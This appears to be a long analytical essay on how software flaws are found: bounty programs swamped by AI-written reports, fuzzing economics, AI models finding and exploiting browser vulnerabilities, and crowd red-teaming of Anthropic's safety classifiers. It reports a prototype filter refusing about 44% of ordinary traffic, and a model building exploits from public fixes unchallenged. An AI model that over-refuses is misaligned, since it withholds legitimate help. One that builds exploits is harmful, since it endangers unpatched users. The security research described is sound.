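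Bounties pay for correct reports and usually charge nothing for wrong ones. This worked tolerably well as long as a convincing report took effort. If the reward is $500 and a report takes $50 worth of time, writing one is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If a language model writes the report for $1, a chance above one in 500 is enough, and the maintainers still have to check it.

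The change is visible in curl's figures. By autumn 2024, after five and a half years, the project had received 477 reports, of which 73 (15%) were real vulnerabilities, 92 were ordinary bugs and 311 were neither. By July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions had been "AI slop", Stenberg's term for plausible but worthless machine-written reports, and only about 5% had been real vulnerabilities. Three or four members of the security team worked on each report, for half an hour to three hours each. If a report takes 3.5 hours of work in total, the team spends about 23 hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 70 hours when 5% are.

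Stenberg tried to discourage bad reports before giving up on rewards. According to LWN, a form that required reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account, and public shaming helped only a little. Others suggested a refundable fee. In the example above, a $25 deposit would raise the break-even chance from 0.2% to about 5%, but Stenberg thought handling international payments would be a burden and a fee would put off some people with real findings. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that rewards would stop on 31 January, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments.

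According to HackerOne's figures for the previous year, reports to comparable open source programs that also paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Money therefore can't be the whole explanation for curl's troubles, though Stenberg suspected it was a large part.

The next few months didn't go as Stenberg expected. The project went back to taking reports through HackerOne in March, and Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that the volume had doubled again while the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%. Nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. In a typical week, described in his weekly letter of 11 April 2026, the project received seven reports, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability. Many recent reports pointed to ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. In his letter of 12 June, he wrote that eighteen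 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release and that he expected close to 50 for the year, compared with about twelve a year before.

Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing, but it didn't reduce the number of reports. The AI tools also improved during the same months, so curl's experience can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show that a large volume of AI-written reports can consist mostly of real problems. That leaves the maintainers with even more work, because they have to fix the real ones.

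Google's experience in the autumn of 2026 looks more like curl's in 2025. In 2025 it paid over 700 researchers a record $17.1 million, 40% more than in 2024, according to Інше ТВ's *Користувачі самі винні* (2026). In March 2026 it warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open source program because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) adds that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and that its other bounties remain open.

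Google published neither the number of submissions nor the share that were valid. Most reports to its bounties already led to no bug in 2023 and 2024, so the volume of reports is probably what changed. Intel suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, but Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that Intel hasn't confirmed AI reports as the reason.

For most of their history, bounties were limited by how many skilled people would search for flaws. Some are now limited by how many reports maintainers can check. Maintainers have to sort real flaws from imaginary ones in everyone's reports, while attackers who use the same tools only have to sort their own results. In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies pledged $12.5 million, less than Google alone paid bounty hunters in 2025, to open source security groups, partly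 to help maintainers cope.

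## Automated search and its rising cost, 2016 to 2020

Bounty programs and vulnerability databases record what people found but not how long they searched. A fuzzer counts every input it tries, so researchers can measure how the yield of a search falls as the effort grows. Google started fuzzing its own software and open source projects continuously in December 2016. By 2020 it was using more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open source projects.

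### How a fuzzer works

Miller and colleagues proposed fuzzing in 1990. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) attributes its popularity to its simplicity and its record of finding real vulnerabilities. Many fuzzers generate inputs by randomly changing a few valid files, called seeds. Two widely used fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, also track which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, they add it to the seeds and change it further.

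Suppose a program accepts a file only if it starts with four particular bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. If the program checks one byte at a time, a fuzzer that tracks coverage can keep an input that gets the first byte right and then work on the second. That takes about 256 attempts per byte, or 1,024 in all.

A fuzzer also needs a sign that something went wrong, usually a crash, but many memory errors don't cause one. OpenSSL, for example, kept running when attackers used Heartbleed to read its memory. Testers therefore add a sanitizer, which inserts checks into the program and stops it as soon as it misuses memory. Fuzzers still miss flaws that break a security rule without setting off any check, such as one that lets a website's customer see another customer's invoices. They also can't find bugs in code that their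 inputs never reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) try to estimate this limit in *Reachable Coverage*.

### What more machines buy

Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how many more flaws a tester finds by adding machines. (Marcel Böhme is not the Rainer Böhme of the iterated weakest-link model.) They used more than four years of processor time on three groups of programs:

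- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open source projects. LibFuzzer ran on each for six hours, four times over.
- 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability. LibFuzzer ran on each for six hours, twenty times over.
- Six other open source programs. AFL ran on each for four days, ten times over, except that it ran on the library libxml2 for 90 days.

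They simulated the extra machines by dividing the times in the logs. If one machine found a bug after 64 minutes, they counted 64 machines as finding it after one minute.

Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new finds. For both crashes and known vulnerabilities, a straight line fitted to the count against the number of doublings explained at least 97% of the variation. Adding machines helped much more with finding the same bugs again. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 fuzzing runs crash, and 512 machines would take less than a minute.

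The result about finding the same bugs faster follows from the way Böhme and Falk simulated the machines, so it isn't really a test. Dividing 355 minutes by 512 gives 42 seconds for any program. The result about new bugs is a real finding, but it concerns running time. The total number of bugs a fuzzer finds grows with the logarithm of how long it runs, as the k/t law predicts. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached also grew roughly logarithmically.

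The simulation also assumes that machines share every useful input instantly. When Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers side by side, the ones that didn't share inputs did little better than fuzzers that ignored coverage. Some programs gave smaller returns than the law predicts. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. For libxml2, coverage suddenly began to rise faster partway through, which a forecast from the earlier data would have missed. The evidence on vulnerabilities themselves comes from only 25 programs with known flaws.

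### Why each new flaw costs more

Both results follow if some flaws are far rarer than others. Suppose a program has twelve flaws and each machine tries a million random inputs an hour. Each input has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering the most common flaw, a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the next, and so on down to 1 in a trillion for the rarest.

| Machines | Flaws found in an hour, on average | Time to match one machine's hour | Chance of finding the one-in-a-billion flaw in an hour |
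|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 60 minutes | 0.1% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 6 minutes | 1% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 36 seconds | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.7 | 3.6 seconds | 63% |

Using ten times as many machines always uncovers one more flaw. It also uncovers the flaws already within reach ten times as fast, and it raises the chance of finding a particular rare flaw almost tenfold until that chance nears certainty.

Böhme and Falk note that their law fails when only one flaw exists or all flaws are equally likely. For example, if all twelve flaws had a chance of one in a billion, one machine would find 0.012 of them in an hour and 1,000 machines would find 7.6. To explain the law, they simulated up to 1,000 flaws, with the same average number of flaws in each doubling of rarity. This is Brady and colleagues' k/ε spread. The simulation shows that this spread would produce the law, but it doesn't show that real programs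 have this spread. Böhme and Falk call it an explanation, not a proof.

They give an example of how the law protects defenders. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding an unknown critical bug in a month, and that one with 250 million would find at most five such bugs.

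The 15% looks like a mistake. It is log 2/log 100, a doubling's share of a hundredfold increase on a log scale, and it should have been multiplied by the five bugs that a hundredfold increase in machines finds. A doubling then finds 0.75 bugs on average, which means about an even chance of at least one. An attacker who starts from scratch with twice Google's machines does better. Five bugs per hundredfold increase makes k about 1.09, so by the earlier formula k·ln(1 + A/D) the attacker expects to find 1.2 bugs that Google has missed, and has a 70% chance of finding at least one.

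The exponential growth in the number of machines needed therefore mainly hinders attackers who want many flaws. When k is 1.09, an attacker who needs only one flaw has an even chance of finding one with slightly fewer machines than the defender used. If k were 0.1, the attacker would need about a thousand times as many machines as the defender for the same chance.

### Counting paths like species

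When a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, the tester cannot tell whether the program is safe or the search was poor, which is the problem James Anderson described. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology to estimate how much the fuzzer has yet to find. An ecologist who collects insects in a rain forest catches the common species many times and misses many of the rare ones. Böhme treats each input as a captured insect, whose species is defined by the path the input takes through the program and whether the program crashes.

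The Good-Turing estimate is a standard way to calculate the chance that the next capture will be a new species. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. If the sample has n captures and f₁ species appear exactly once, the estimate is

f₁/n.

If one capture is removed at random from a sample of n, its species is missing from the rest only if that species appeared exactly once, which is true of f₁ captures. The next capture should belong to a new species about as often, or f₁/n of the time. If 10 of 1,000 inputs took paths that no other input took, the next input has about a 1% chance of taking a new path.

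Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that only one input had taken, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63,600,000, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, the chance was 0.8 in a million. The expected wait for a new path had grown from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

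AFL found no crashes during the week. The first input to crash the program would also belong to a new species, so the chance that the next input crashes the program is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species. This limit applies only to a single input. At a chance of 0.8 in a million per input, another 124.8 million inputs could reach up to 95 new paths, and the estimate doesn't show whether any of them contains a vulnerability.

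The estimate is closely related to the k/t law. With the k/ε spread, the expected number of species seen exactly once after t tests is

∫ (k/ε) · εt · e^(−εt) dε = k,

however long the search has lasted. Dividing by the number of tests gives k/t again, so a tester can estimate k by counting the things that have happened once. In libjpeg-turbo the count fell from 447 to 95 while the number of inputs doubled. The paths that AFL could reach were running out, which the k/ε spread does not allow.

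### When the odds change during the search

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every input comes from the same random process, but AFL changes its seeds as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, note that the chance of finding a particular error therefore rises over time, and they propose new estimates to correct for this. In the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes. A related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%.

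Böhme's estimates of the total number of paths were also unsteady. His formula gives about 6,400 paths after 12 hours but 5,200 after 24, fewer than the 5,392 that AFL had found by the end of the week. In tests on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, he found that the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

An attacker who tests differently is a more serious problem, because the estimate covers only inputs that AFL can generate from its seeds. Suppose a program compares four bytes in a single step and no seed contains the right values. AFL gets past the check about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the estimate may fall below one in a million while all the code behind the check is still untested. An attacker who reads the code can find the four bytes and enter them. Brady and colleagues had warned of the same error with human testers.

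### When both sides search harder

Better tools help attackers as well as defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who gains when both invest more. They compared the problem to building a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, so completing the wall much more than doubles the protection.

Their model of software has N flaws, all equally easy to find. Each side finds a random selection in proportion to its effort until none are left, and the defender fixes everything it finds. Suppose each side finds any given flaw with chance x. The attacker has found a flaw that the defender has missed with chance x(1 − x), so the attacker alone holds on average

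N · x · (1 − x)

flaws. For a program with 100 flaws:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker has, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search very little, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two rarely find the same flaws. Rescorla described this situation. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, extra effort on both sides helps the defender on average. But even if both sides find 99% of the flaws, an attacker who needs only one still has a 63% chance of having one that the defender missed.

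The reversal happens only if the defender can find nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense, where they expect growth on both sides to keep favoring the attacker. It is impossible in a program whose rare flaws never run out. With the k/ε spread and equal effort, the attacker has on average k·ln 2 flaws that the defender has not found. This number stays the same however hard both sides search, so higher investment favors neither.

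The program with twelve flaws of unequal rarity behaves like both models in turn. Whether each side tries a thousand inputs or a hundred billion, the attacker finds on average about a third of a flaw that the defender misses. At ten trillion inputs each, that average falls almost to zero, because the defender has very probably found even the one-in-a-trillion flaw. In 2018, OSS-Fuzz was already running about ten trillion inputs a day, divided among more than 50 projects. A defender could therefore find every flaw in such a program within months, provided the code stayed the same and the fuzzer could reach them all.

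Garfinkel and Dafoe's model adds no new flaws, but real programs keep gaining them. Suppose programmers add g equally rare flaws a year, and each side finds any given flaw at the rate r per year. Over the long run, the attacker alone holds on average

g/(2r)

flaws. With ten new flaws a year and r equal to 1, that is five flaws. If both sides search ten times as fast, it falls to 0.5, but if the company also writes ten times as much code of the same quality, it goes back to five. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly conclude that automated search will favor defenders in the long run if they can find most of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. They thought the short-term effect ambiguous, and they were writing years before AI systems began to find flaws in large numbers.

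They also expected that highly optimized tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps the defender. If the two sides' finds have a correlation of ρ, only the attacker holds N·x·(1 − x)·(1 − ρ) of the flaws, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts the peak in the table from 25 to 5. Public fuzzers should raise the correlation, since a vendor can run them before release and remove the flaws that others would find with them. Attackers can lower it by building private tools or reading the code for flaws that fuzzers miss. RAND's private collection of exploits, which overlapped little with public finds, may be an example.

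## AI systems as finders of software flaws, 2024 to 2026

A fuzzer can't test code that its inputs never reach, but a person who reads the code can often work out how to reach it. For a long time only skilled people could do this, and they found many of the flaws that fuzzers missed. Language models now do part of this work, and they started by helping fuzzers reach more code.

A fuzzer needs a small program, called a fuzzing target, to pass its inputs to each part of the software. Google used language models to write these targets for 272 open source projects, though fuzzers still did the searching. According to FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026), the new targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code and exposed 26 unknown vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that may have been there for two decades.

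### Reading, guessing and testing

In newer systems, the model itself searches for flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system that points the model to a particular file, tells it the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The model reads the code, guesses how it might fail, then writes and runs a test. A sanitizer, the same kind of check that fuzzers use, reports whether the test caused a memory error, and guesses that the test doesn't confirm are not passed on to engineers.

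In Mozilla's earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could read risky code and list suspected flaws, but too many of these were wrong for the method to be practical. Adding the test, along with using better models, made it practical.

A fuzzer makes millions of attempts, each taking little computation and little account of what the input means, while a language model makes far fewer and aims each one at a particular weakness. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. A flaw may appear only when a line runs with particular values, so the share of the code a fuzzer has run overstates how well it has tested the program.

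Like fuzzing, the method relies on a sanitizer that can confirm only memory errors. For other kinds of flaw, someone has to decide what counts as proof.

### The counts, and who made them

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, according to Anthropic's security researchers. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It must date from about 1999, so it was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it.

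Several other organizations have published counts since then:

| Date (2026) | Who searched, and where | Flaws | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | OpenAI, in Firefox | 81 | OpenAI |
| October | OpenAI, in Firefox | 41, all high severity | Mozilla |
| May | Microsoft, in Windows networking and login code | 16, four of them critical | Microsoft |
| April | Mozilla, in Firefox, with Mythos Preview | 271, of which 180 high severity | Mozilla |
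| April | Anthropic, in many programs, with Mythos Preview | "thousands" | Anthropic |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, in Firefox, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | Mozilla |

Google's Big Sleep project has used AI to find previously unknown flaws in open source software, including one in the database program SQLite. OpenAI gives the security firm Trail of Bits access to its models to search open source projects for flaws.

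Anthropic's "thousands" is the weakest figure in the table. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level of it in 98%. This shows that the model rates severity well, but not how many of the remaining reports are correct or whether the 198 were typical. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells access to the model.

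Mozilla's figures are better evidence, because its own engineers had to fix every bug. They shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Of the flaws fixed, Mythos Preview found 271 in Firefox 150, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with fuzzing and other older methods and the rest with AI. AI systems run by Mozilla therefore accounted for about four in five of the fixes. The models added to the older methods, which still found as many flaws as before.

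Some readers doubted the figure of 271 because the public advisories for Firefox 150 credited only three flaws to Claude. Mozilla explained that it grouped the flaws its own team found under a few shared entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error. They warn that advisory counts are not a reliable measure of security, since this change alone would make Firefox look much buggier.

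A high severity rating doesn't mean an attacker could use the flaw on its own. Mozilla assigns the rating when a bug causes a dangerous kind of memory error, without trying to build an attack. Firefox displays each website inside a sandbox, a confined process with little access to the rest of the computer, so attackers usually need to use several flaws in sequence.

The cost of finding flaws this way is hard to establish. Live in the Future reports Anthropic's figures for one search of OpenBSD's network code, which took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. That is about $20 a run and a few hundred dollars a flaw, much less than the flat $3,000 bounty that Mozilla used to pay. These figures leave out the time people spent checking the results and fixing the flaws.

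OpenAI's November count of 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities comes from the company alone, and it may include some of the 41 that Mozilla had credited to OpenAI ten days earlier. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also sent Mozilla suggested fixes. OpenAI said that the same model had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders.

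### Whether defenders can find them all

When Mozilla announced the 271 fixes, it claimed that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Holley, quoted by the blogger Nick R.J., argues that attackers benefit from the gap between the flaws that machines can find and those that people can find. Defenders have run fuzzers for years, so the flaws that fuzzers can find are mostly gone. An attacker can still spend months of skilled work finding one of the others. If a model can find every flaw that a skilled person can, defenders can find those flaws too, leaving none for attackers to find. He says that Mozilla has found no category or complexity of flaw that people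 can find and Mythos Preview can't.

Holley argues that defenders can now look for the same kinds of flaw as attackers, which they couldn't do when they had only fuzzers. This is a stronger argument than saying that search has become easier. Under the k/t law, only the ratio of the two sides' efforts matters, so if search becomes equally easy for both, neither gains an advantage.

Some evidence suggests that models find the same flaws as other searchers. OpenAI reported that its Codex Security agent had independently identified the vulnerable code behind four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed. That share is far above the 13% rediscovery rate that Herr and colleagues found in browsers and other software, but it comes from only six flaws in one program, and OpenAI chose the example. If the overlap is typical, finding and fixing flaws first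 is worth much more than it was when Rescorla wrote, because attackers with similar models would soon have found the same ones. Leaving a known flaw unfixed would be more dangerous for the same reason.

The claim that the stock of flaws is finite has less support so far. Firefox 159 appeared on 27 October 2026, two weeks after version 158. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, it fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity. That is about 12 a day, compared with 14 a day in April and fewer than one a day in 2025. The comparison is rough because it sets one release against a whole month, but flaws had not run out after six months of intensive searching. They may have been getting scarcer while better models and more searchers kept the number of fixes high. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

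People reported 30 vulnerabilities a year in OpenSSL during the clean-up that followed Heartbleed, and about seven a year from 2017 to 2019. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, written from inside the project, gives 43 published vulnerabilities for the latest twelve months. Paid developers, auditors and fuzzers had been searching the library for a decade, and AI systems still found many flaws, as Brady and colleagues would have expected of any new tester.

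Developers also keep adding flaws. AI coding tools increase security debt, meaning known problems left unfixed, according to a Linux Foundation report summarized in OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Mozilla warned in its announcement that AI-written programs may become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs may grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. In the model with g new flaws a year, faster searching helps only if g doesn't rise just as fast.

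Mozilla may have gained more from an older kind of defense, which removes a whole class of flaw at once. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with shared objects that its privileged code relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of repairing each case. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed. Ross Anderson suggested removing whole classes of flaw in 2001, and such a fix keeps working however easy it becomes to search for flaws.

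### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In most models of the contest, a defender fixes a flaw on finding it. In practice somebody has to check the report, write a fix, test it and release it, and then every user has to install it. Suppose a project's maintainers can fix 20 flaws a month. If searching turns up 40 a month instead of 20, they still fix 20 and the rest wait. An attacker who finds twice as many flaws can use all of them. Once repair is the slowest step, making flaws easier to find helps attackers more than defenders, even if both sides search equally well.

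OpenSSL received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70 a month. About one in ten of the little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months led to a published vulnerability. According to an Infosecurity Magazine article, rejecting a report can take more expert time than confirming one, since it is often harder to show that nobody could exploit a problem. Tools like Mozilla's reduce this work by attaching a working test, but only if the person sending the report has used such a tool.

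Mozilla coped with its flood of flaws because it had the staff. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla says the work took long days over several months. Few open source projects could do the same, and curl and Google's open source bounty have already had to stop paying for reports or stop accepting them.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities across the industry passed 100,000 for 2026 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That autumn an IBM executive was still citing a forecast of about 66,000 for the year, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Part of the rise may come from bookkeeping changes like Mozilla's. Linus Torvalds has seen signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches for Linux has peaked, but Anthropic's deputy security chief expects it to get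 worse.

Correcting the code is often a small part of dealing with a software flaw. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier, so why fixing them*, describes an IBM and Red Hat report on what happens afterwards. One study it cites found that serious flaws in applications took an average of 55 days to fix. Another found that half of the flaws in third-party components were still open after 358 days. IBM and Red Hat also modeled a hypothetical flaw in one Java component. They estimated that 285,000 applications could be using the component and that fixing them separately would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application. Finding such a flaw might now cost a few hundred dollars, and it needs to be found only once.

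Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found. Patching in a hurry is also risky. In one week of November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, and the *Wall Street Journal* linked them to rushed patches. That explanation is plausible, though Hendrix and Faler say only that the outages suggest it.

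### Attacks built from the fixes

Li and Paxson had shown that open source projects often publish a fix well before users receive it. Reading the fix and working out an attack used to take an expert, which limited the damage. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, tested whether a model could do it alone. They used GLM 5.3, which the company Z.ai released in August as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

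Ament and colleagues gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It built a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the fastest in 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. None of the companies providing the model refused the work or stopped it, although the researchers had described it only as a security exercise.

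The $1,000 covered only the last step. Building and testing the setup cost more than $100,000, so an amateur could not have repeated the experiment for $1,000 at the time. The six successes aren't independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on one further flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159. A similar effort against Chrome, also costing about $100,000, failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

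Keeping source code secret may not protect programs for long. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out from a Windows update what Microsoft has fixed, although Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same. In Anderson's terms, the models are reducing λ, the extra difficulty of working without the source code.

Both browsers now release updates every week, which still leaves an attacker several days if the model needs only a day or two. Mozilla announced further measures on 29 October. According to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla will try to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of defense at the same time, so that an attacker who learns of one flaw from a fix has to find the next without that help. Mozilla already keeps some of its tests private until users have the update, because a test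 can reveal what triggers the flaw.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents weaken embargoes, the agreements under which developers keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, because the agents can piece together an attack from small public clues. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that developers made in a project's main code but never copied into the versions people use. Searching for these missing fixes has gone from very hard to very easy, for attackers as well as for researchers like Nisimi.

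### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic tried to give defenders time by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open source security groups. In October 2026 it replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

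The head start was short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself, and later rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a similar level. GLM 5.3 arrived about four months after Anthropic's announcement. Nobody has shown that it matches Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws, but it can turn published fixes into attacks, which is enough to threaten anyone who patches slowly.

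Browsers can be patched well within four months, but most companies need longer. If firms close flaws in outside components at a steady rate with a half-life of 358 days, 79% of the flaws are still open after four months, and 99.6% are still open after two days, the most time that GLM 5.3 needed. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders if they can make patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox comes close to meeting this condition, but much of the software that companies run does not.

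So far, the surge in discovered flaws has not clearly led to a surge in break-ins. Cisco's security researchers titled their third-quarter review "Discovery ≠ Exploitation", and Dataminr, a threat-monitoring company, has questioned whether a wave of breaches is arriving. However, attacks that exploit a flaw quietly may not appear in anyone's figures for months.

Some users will never get the patches. Firefox 159 doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or earlier, or on macOS 10.14 or earlier. Mozilla offers those users an older version, which it will update until March 2027. After that, whenever Mozilla publishes a fix for a flaw in code that the old version shares, attackers will be able to learn from the fix how to break into computers still running that version, which will remain unpatched.

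## Crowds against language model safeguards, 2023 to 2026

Companies that sell language models train them to refuse certain requests and add filters, and outsiders try to get past both. Attackers need no source code or special tools, so it is easy to recruit a crowd to test these safeguards. Large public contests began in 2023, when visitors to DEF CON, a yearly hackers' conference in Las Vegas, attacked chatbots from several companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, count the DEF CON events among the contests that have produced millions of attempts to break models.

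The results depend heavily on what organizers count as success. One forbidden answer would not help much with a complicated project such as making a chemical weapon, so Anthropic's researchers set a harder target, the universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most of the forbidden requests in a subject.

### An invited crowd and an open one

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built around its Claude models. One model checks what the user writes, and another checks the answer as Claude produces it and cuts it off if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trained both on examples it generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden topics, which it called a constitution. The constitution in this paper covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

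Anthropic tested a prototype through a bounty program on HackerOne. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic scored their answers against a checklist of key facts for each question, which it had written using answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the program, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

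None of the 113 reports got past the filters on all ten questions, and nine got past them on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports. Anthropic estimated the effort from usage logs and participants' self-reported hours, which may be overstated. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Excluding small survey payments, the bounty paid about $92,000, or roughly $20 an hour.

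Requiring answers to all ten questions reverses the claimed asymmetry, because the attacker must succeed on every question while the defender needs to block only one. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Sharma and colleagues extend the idea to a weapons project with many steps. If the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. They call this model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent, but an approach that works on one question will probably work on similar ones. An attacker may also be able to look up a missing step elsewhere.

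The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues found that the participants' highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the filters.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to anyone for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post on the results, reports that nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It had announced prizes on the third day and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The post reports 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. It also reports that 339 people passed the first question, so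 the participant count seems to leave out anyone who didn't get that far.

It is tempting to conclude that the larger crowd found what the smaller one had missed. But the open challenge probably involved fewer hours, because its participants spent about 11 hours each, compared with 26 in the bounty. Suppose that in both tests people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be

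e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 28%.

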